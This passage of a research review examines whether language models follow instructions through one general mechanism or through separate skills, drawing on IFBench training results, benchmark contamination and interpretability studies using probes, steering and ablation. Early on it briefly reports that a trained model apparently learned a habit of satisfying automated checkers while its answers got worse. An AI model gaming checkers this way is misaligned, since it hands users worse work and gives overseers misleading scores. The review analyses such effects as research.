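A higher score after training can have several causes, and each leaves a different pattern.

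| Result after training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the rewarded constraint types improve | Separate skills |
| New types improve if they use a practised operation, such as counting | Broader skills, still separate from one another |
| New types, rewordings and novel combinations all improve | A more general change |
| The old model does as well with a better prompt or more attempts | Training drew out an existing ability |
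| Checker scores rise while answers get worse | A new habit of satisfying checkers |

Tülu's rise from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench rules out the possibility that it learned only skills confined to the rewarded types of instruction. The fall in answer quality suggests that it also learned a habit of satisfying checkers, which can be true alongside a more general change. Pyatkin and colleagues didn't test whether the trained model is better at handling rewordings of one requirement or instructions to give wrong answers, so the evidence for a more general change is incomplete.

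Tülu may also have been able to meet many of the new constraints already, but done so too rarely. Suppose the original model had a 25.5% chance of success on every prompt. Two independent attempts would then include a success 1 − 0.745² = 44.5% of the time, almost exactly the trained model's score. The chance actually differs between prompts, and a second attempt does not help on prompts the model always fails, so the original model would probably need more than two attempts to match that score. Still, the calculation shows that a little hidden ability could explain the gain. Researchers could settle the question by sampling the original model repeatedly on the same prompts. If the trained model meets constraints that the original never met in hundreds of attempts, training has added to what the model can do.

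Agrawal and colleagues tried the other option, improving the prompt. They had a language model read a record of failed attempts and rewrite the prompt, and their search kept the versions that did best.

| IFBench score | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 36.9 | 47.8 |
| Rewritten prompt | 38.6 | 52.7 |
| Rewritten prompt, merged from several versions | 28.2 | 56.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.9 | not tested |

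For GPT-4.1 Mini, changing the prompt alone added up to eight points, so much of the ability was already there. For Qwen3 8B, neither a new prompt nor reinforcement learning helped much. IFBench has only 300 prompts, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The reinforcement learning was also brief, at 24,000 sampled responses, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues usually prepared 60,000 to 100,000 prompts and sampled sixteen responses to each. The shorter run's failure doesn't contradict their gains, but researchers who report such gains should compare them with the best prompt available.

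Finding that training only drew out an existing ability would not count against a general mechanism. A base model might have acquired such a mechanism in pretraining, as Hewitt and colleagues' results allow, and used it unreliably until later training made it dominant. The finding would only mean that the gain isn't evidence that reward training *created* the mechanism.

### When tests become training data

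Scores on IFBench have risen steeply since its release, when models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* lists xAI's Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. These scores no longer show how models handle constraints they haven't trained on, because the constraints and their checkers are public and developers seldom disclose what they train their models on.

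IFBench scores suggest that specific training matters. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) reported in May 2026 that scores cluster by developer rather than by general ability. GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis' overall index. An Artificial Analysis staff member attributes this to developers' priorities, since instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of training on code and tools. Opus 4.7 came second among 15 models in Vasileva's test of many simultaneous constraints, so it doesn't lack a general ability to meet constraints. A model that prioritizes the request over the constraint would also lose points on IFBench.

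This kind of exposure weakens counter-conventional tests the most, because once a developer has trained a model on prompts that forbid lists, prose is the conventional response to those prompts. In the earlier example, the model had a 90% chance of passing the "no lists" test if it used a general mechanism and a 30% chance if it relied on habit, a ratio of 3. If there is an even chance that the developer trained on such prompts, and that training would raise the pass rate under habit to 90%, the overall chance of a pass under habit is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. The ratio falls to 1.5. If the developer certainly trained on such prompts, the ratio is 1 and a pass provides no evidence for a general mechanism over habit.

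New items restore some of that force, but they are needed often. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that models now take only months to reach the top of tests that designers expected to last for years. One response is to keep producing items. Goldstein and colleagues released the software that generates their test with the test itself, and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, continually collects problems from new competitions. Fresh items prevent a model from relying on memorised answers, but it may still have practised the type, so a thousand new prompts that forbid lists would still test a trained skill. Testing for a general mechanism requires types of instruction that nobody has published, such as a new convention to break or an operation that no existing checker covers.

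The alternative is to keep the test private, as Artificial Analysis does with some of its evaluations of office work and programming. Developers then can't train on the items before the first test. However, outsiders can't check the items for errors like those Dong and colleagues found in IFEval. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the prompts to the company that trains it, so a private set is most reliable the first time a researcher uses it.

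## What measurements inside the model show

Some researchers study activations, the numbers each layer of a model computes for each token, because a higher score after training doesn't show what the training changed inside the model. If one shared process handles every instruction, it might produce a common pattern in the activations. Outsiders can inspect activations only in models whose developers publish the weights, and the models researchers have examined for this purpose are small, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters.

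### Probes, steering and ablation

The activations at one layer and token form a vector h, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A direction is a vector v of length 1, and the dot product v·h measures how far h extends along v.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from h. The simplest kind computes v·h and compares the result with a threshold to predict, for example, whether the model will comply. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it. If a model often breaks instructions about lists, a probe could predict its failures just by detecting that the prompt mentions lists.

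Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. If the output changes, the direction can influence behaviour. But many other changes to h might have the same effect, so researchers need to compare v with random directions of the same strength.

Ablation removes a direction:

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

If removing a direction stops the model from following instructions but not from writing fluently, the model needed that direction to follow them. If nothing changes, the direction may be irrelevant, or the model may have another way of following instructions.

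### A direction that predicts compliance

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, looked for signs of compliance in a model's activations before it wrote anything. They combined 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé, with five types of instruction: include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, repeat a word a minimum number of times, add placeholders in square brackets, and end with a given phrase. Four models answered the prompts, checkers marked whether each answer complied, and the researchers trained probes to predict compliance from the activations at the end of each prompt.

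Heo and colleagues scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. The probes scored 0.74 to 0.88 on tasks left out of their training, but only 0.50 to 0.56 on types of instruction left out of it. Using 23 types of instruction instead of five did not help. They conclude that there may be no global direction for following instructions.

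Even the result on new tasks may be weak evidence of a general mechanism, because the models obeyed some types of instruction far more often than others. Llama 2 7B followed 86% of instructions to repeat a word but only 19% of instructions to avoid keywords. A probe could score well just by recognising the type of instruction. The published success rates are enough to calculate how well guessing from the type alone would do.

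| Model | Probe, new tasks | Guess from type alone | Probe, new types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

In every model, the guess does slightly better than the probe, assuming that each probe covered all five types together, as the description of the experiment suggests. If the probes only recognised the type, that would also explain why they failed on new types, since recognising the type doesn't help separate successes from failures within it. It is therefore unclear whether the probes detected anything about compliance itself. Scoring them within each type would help settle this.

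The researchers also steered the models along the direction their probes had found. This raised success rates by 2 to 6 percentage points, while steering along random directions lowered them by 2 to 8. The direction therefore influences behaviour, but only slightly, and in two of the four models most of its advantage over random directions came from the random ones lowering success. Steering two of the models the opposite way lowered success only 2 or 3 points more than random directions did, though the researchers had kept the steering weak to protect answer quality.

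In a smaller test, Heo and colleagues changed 20 prompts that banned keywords and measured how the activations moved in two Llama models. Rewording a prompt moved the activations along the direction more than making the instruction easier or the task more familiar did. This suggests that the direction reflects wording as well as content.

### One vector for each instruction

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, looked for a separate direction for each instruction. They ran each request with and without an instruction such as "answer in lowercase", and averaged the difference in activations at the end of the prompt:

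v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ).

Here hᵢ⁺ comes from request i with the instruction and hᵢ from the same request without it. Averaging over N requests removes most of what is specific to any one of them. The researchers then rescaled v and added it at one layer while the model answered new requests.

When the prompt contained no instruction, four models met the format requirements by accident about 10% of the time. Adding the vector raised this to about 30%. With the instruction written in the prompt, the models complied 60% to 90% of the time, and adding the vector clearly raised compliance further in two of them. The vectors therefore carry part of an instruction's effect from one request to another, but they raise compliance much less than the written instruction does.

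Most vectors helped with only one instruction. The clearest exception was the vector from prompts that asked for a brief answer, which also helped Phi-3 keep to limits of one to five sentences. It did so by shortening responses in general. Without any length instruction, one film plot fell from 324 words to 23 as the researchers increased the vector's strength. The model still needed some other process to turn a particular limit into a suitable length.

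Averaged vectors failed for two kinds of instruction. The vector for ending with a required phrase probably worked poorly because each prompt specified a different phrase, and averaging removed the differences. The vectors for excluding a word made that word more likely, much as naming a banned word sometimes did in Rana's tests. Stolfo and colleagues got better results by computing a vector for including the word and subtracting it.

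Habit does not easily explain these results, since the vectors produced behaviour that the requests alone rarely produced. The results fit the idea that the model has separate skills for different instructions, because nearly every instruction needed its own vector. But a general mechanism would also produce different activations for different instructions, because it would have to represent what each one requires.

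The researchers also steered Phi-3 with two vectors at once, adding each at a different layer, and compliance improved for both format and length. Vectors from instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models also improved compliance in the corresponding base models. This agrees with Hewitt and colleagues' evidence that pretraining already provides much of what a model needs to follow instructions.

### Steering in random directions

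Improved compliance after steering is weak evidence of a dedicated direction if random directions also improve it. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B conflicting instructions from the system prompt and the user, and tried to steer it towards the system prompt. The learned vector made the model more likely to obey an instruction whether it came from the system prompt or the user. According to the paper's abstract, random directions also increased compliance.

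The evidence for this is weak. The test of random directions used a single question, "What is the capital of China?" The system prompt required an answer of fewer than five words, and the user required at least 30. Strong steering in a random direction shortened the answer, which brought it closer to the system prompt's limit. But when the two instructions were swapped, the answer stayed at about one word at every steering strength, although the system prompt now required at least 30. A tendency towards short answers explains both results without any increase in obedience.

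Some of the apparent compliance under the learned vector came from damage to the model. With the vector at high strength, the model answered the question about China with "I is a fascinating city known at the West." In another test, the user asked for the word "like" at least ten times, and the steered model used it 339 times in a meaningless loop, which a checker would count as a success. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) calls this kind of problem "oversteering", in which emphasising the instruction makes the text worse.

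Heo and colleagues' random directions lowered compliance in all four models, so random steering doesn't generally help. Zeng's result is still a reason to doubt gains reported without a random control or a quality check, especially when an instruction only requires a shorter answer. It matters less for Stolfo and colleagues' lowercase result, since random damage would rarely put a whole response in lowercase. They also checked quality and found that steering usually lowered it about as much as adding the written instruction did, though steering sometimes produced repetition or nonsense.

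### Probes across nine tasks

In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) make the most direct argument against a shared process. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B on nine tasks: character count, word count, JSON format, including a word, excluding a word, topic, sentiment, toxicity and formality.

Specialist probes were trained on each task separately to tell responses that met the request from responses that didn't, and general probes were trained on all nine tasks together. If the model represented compliance in the same way across tasks, a general probe should do about as well as the specialists.

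| Model | Specialist probes, range | Specialist probes, average | General probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66–0.84 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69–0.82 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.60–0.84 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

These figures are accuracies averaged over all layers and positions in the text, including positions where the probes did no better than chance (0.5). The general probe scored 4 to 8 points below the average specialist, though it beat the topic specialist in every model. It also scored lower when the researchers compared the best accuracies across layers.

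The specialist probes usually transferred poorly to other tasks. Some related tasks were exceptions. In Llama, the topic probe scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on sentiment and word exclusion. The researchers also ablated the information that one task's probe relied on and measured how far the accuracy of another task's probe fell. Most pairs showed little dependence, and any dependence was often in one direction only. Removing the general probe's information had little effect on most specialist probes.

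Probes at positions between the prompt and the response did no better than chance. Their accuracy rose sharply once the response began and stayed between 0.85 and 0.95. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models monitor their compliance as they write rather than planning it beforehand. The researchers describe instruction following as coordination of many skills, not one universal mechanism.

Their appendix, however, shows that the models were not writing these responses. The researchers collected the texts in advance from four language models and existing datasets, then passed each prompt and text through the model together. Half of the texts were correct. The incorrect half were correct answers to other versions of the same task. For example, they paired a good 20-word sentence with a prompt that asked for five words.

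The lack of a signal before the response follows from this design. These models process text from left to right, so the activations before a response depend only on the prompt. If the same prompt is followed equally often by a correct and an incorrect text, its activations are the same in both cases, and no probe can do better than chance. The result would be the same whether or not the model plans its own responses.

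The study's probes detect whether a text satisfies a request. A model could represent this while reading even if it never obeyed such requests. A text's length and tone are different properties, so it isn't surprising that different activations reveal them. The study is therefore evidence against a single internal signal for "this text meets the request", but it provides little evidence on whether one process turns instructions into responses.

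The ablation results have a similar limitation. Rocchetti and Ferrara removed information from recorded activations and tested their probes on what was left, but they did not test whether the model could still follow instructions. That would require removing the information while the model generated its responses and counting how often they complied.

Neither Zeng's study nor Rocchetti and Ferrara's settles whether a model's activations show, before it starts writing, that it will comply. Zeng did use the model's own responses, and probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted from the last token of the prompt whether the response would obey the system prompt, the user or neither, with scores above 0.89. This seems to be the signal that Rocchetti and Ferrara missed, but Zeng pooled the three outcomes in a way that lets a probe score well just by predicting how common each outcome is. If the outcomes made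 up 80%, 10% and 10% of responses, predicting those shares every time would score 0.85 without using the prompt.

### Instructions and examples

A user can specify the same task with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", or with examples, such as "Japan, Tokyo" and "Chile, Santiago". Given Egypt, both lead to the answer Cairo. If a model converted the instruction and the examples into the same representation of the task, that would suggest a shared process that depends on what the task is, not on how the user specifies it.

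*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tested this question on about 50 simple tasks. The researchers recorded the average output of each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, on prompts where the model succeeded. They then inserted each average into the model as it processed uninformative prompts, and selected the 20 heads that did most to restore the right answer. The sum of those heads' average outputs is a "function vector", which they could add to the model's internal state as it processed a prompt that did not specify the task.

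Adding function vectors from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the top 20 attention heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only 7 in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models, and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Adding both kinds of vector usually worked better than adding one, though for some models adding the same vector twice helped about as much. Davidson and colleagues conclude that models use different but partly overlapping mechanisms for the two kinds of prompt.

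The overlap is small but well above chance. The 8-billion-parameter Llama has 1,024 attention heads, so two random sets of 20 would share about 0.4 heads on average, a tenth of the observed number. The shared heads also tended to lie in later layers, where their outputs for the two kinds of prompt were more alike. We would expect this if the model processes instructions and examples by different routes that partly converge. The researchers say they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed.

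### Instruction vectors

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied how a model stores an instruction before it sees the question. They gave Olmo 2 models pairs of tasks that differed only in the instruction, such as stating an adjective's comparative or its antonym. They copied the activations from the instruction's last token, which they call "instruction vectors", into a run that contained the adjective but no instruction. This moved the correct answer up the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so the copied activations carried information about what to do.

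The model formed these activations before it processed the adjective. They are better evidence of advance preparation than the probe results, because changing them changed the model's output. They show that the model represents the task early, but not that it has planned an answer or will perform the task correctly.

The researchers then wrote 200 rewordings of each instruction. A probe identified the task from the activations alone more than 98% of the time. This suggests that the representation survives rewording, but rewordings of one task may also share words that identify it, such as "antonym" or "opposite". Base models separated the tasks as well as models with further training did, so this ability came from pretraining.

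Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced the strongest attention links from the instruction to the answer in 1-billion-parameter models to see how the models used the instruction vectors. For most of the four tasks they compared, much the same attention heads were active in the early layers, but different heads were active in later layers. They suggest that the shared early processing forms a representation of the instruction, which then selects a circuit for the task.

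On this account, the model would read every instruction through the same general mechanism but carry it out with separate circuits for particular skills, so a new instruction would succeed only if a suitable circuit existed. The evidence is limited because the tasks required one-word answers and the tracing only observed the model without intervening in it. The early heads might also handle any sentence in much the same way, which the researchers could check by tracing statements that contain no instruction.

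### Many overlapping mechanisms

Training rewards a good response whatever process produced it, so a model could learn several mechanisms for one ability and those mechanisms could stay separate. The partly overlapping attention heads that Davidson and colleagues found are consistent with this, as are the partly shared components that *Weight Patching* describes for six IFEval tasks.

When mechanisms overlap, removing one at a time can make each look less important than it is. Suppose a model has two, each of which alone would make it obey 90% of instructions of every kind. If their failures are independent and either one is enough, the model obeys 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99% of instructions. Removing one lowers this by only 9 percentage points, although that mechanism alone works on 90% of instructions. Testing layers one at a time can also miss parts that work only in combination. Bigoulaeva and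 colleagues found that copying activations from two layers together often helped more than the sum of the gains from copying each alone.

A "general" mechanism could mean several things inside a model. In the strictest sense, a single direction in the model's activations would indicate or control compliance with every instruction. The probes' failure to transfer is evidence against this, at least in small models. But a model could use a shared process without such a direction. A calculator uses the same circuit to add 2 and 3 as to add 40 and 50, but the signals in the circuit differ. Likewise, a model could use one process to follow "no lists" and "exactly eight words" even if its activations in the two cases had little in common.

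Mechanistic generality can also be defined more loosely, as the degree to which mechanisms are shared across kinds of instruction. A model might have one process for reading instructions and many for carrying them out, or a few broad mechanisms that each cover many kinds of instruction. Such a model could still have the behavioural generality that a user needs, provided that its mechanisms also work on instructions unlike those in training.

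Researchers could test whether different kinds of instruction rely on the same components by identifying a group of components on some kinds and removing it while the model responds to others. If compliance fell across most of the new kinds, and fell further than when they removed the same number of random components, the group would be broadly shared. The model would also have to remain fluent and able to do the same tasks without the added instruction, since otherwise the removal might just have damaged it. If removing the group made the model return to its conventional responses, the group was probably helping it to act on the instruction.
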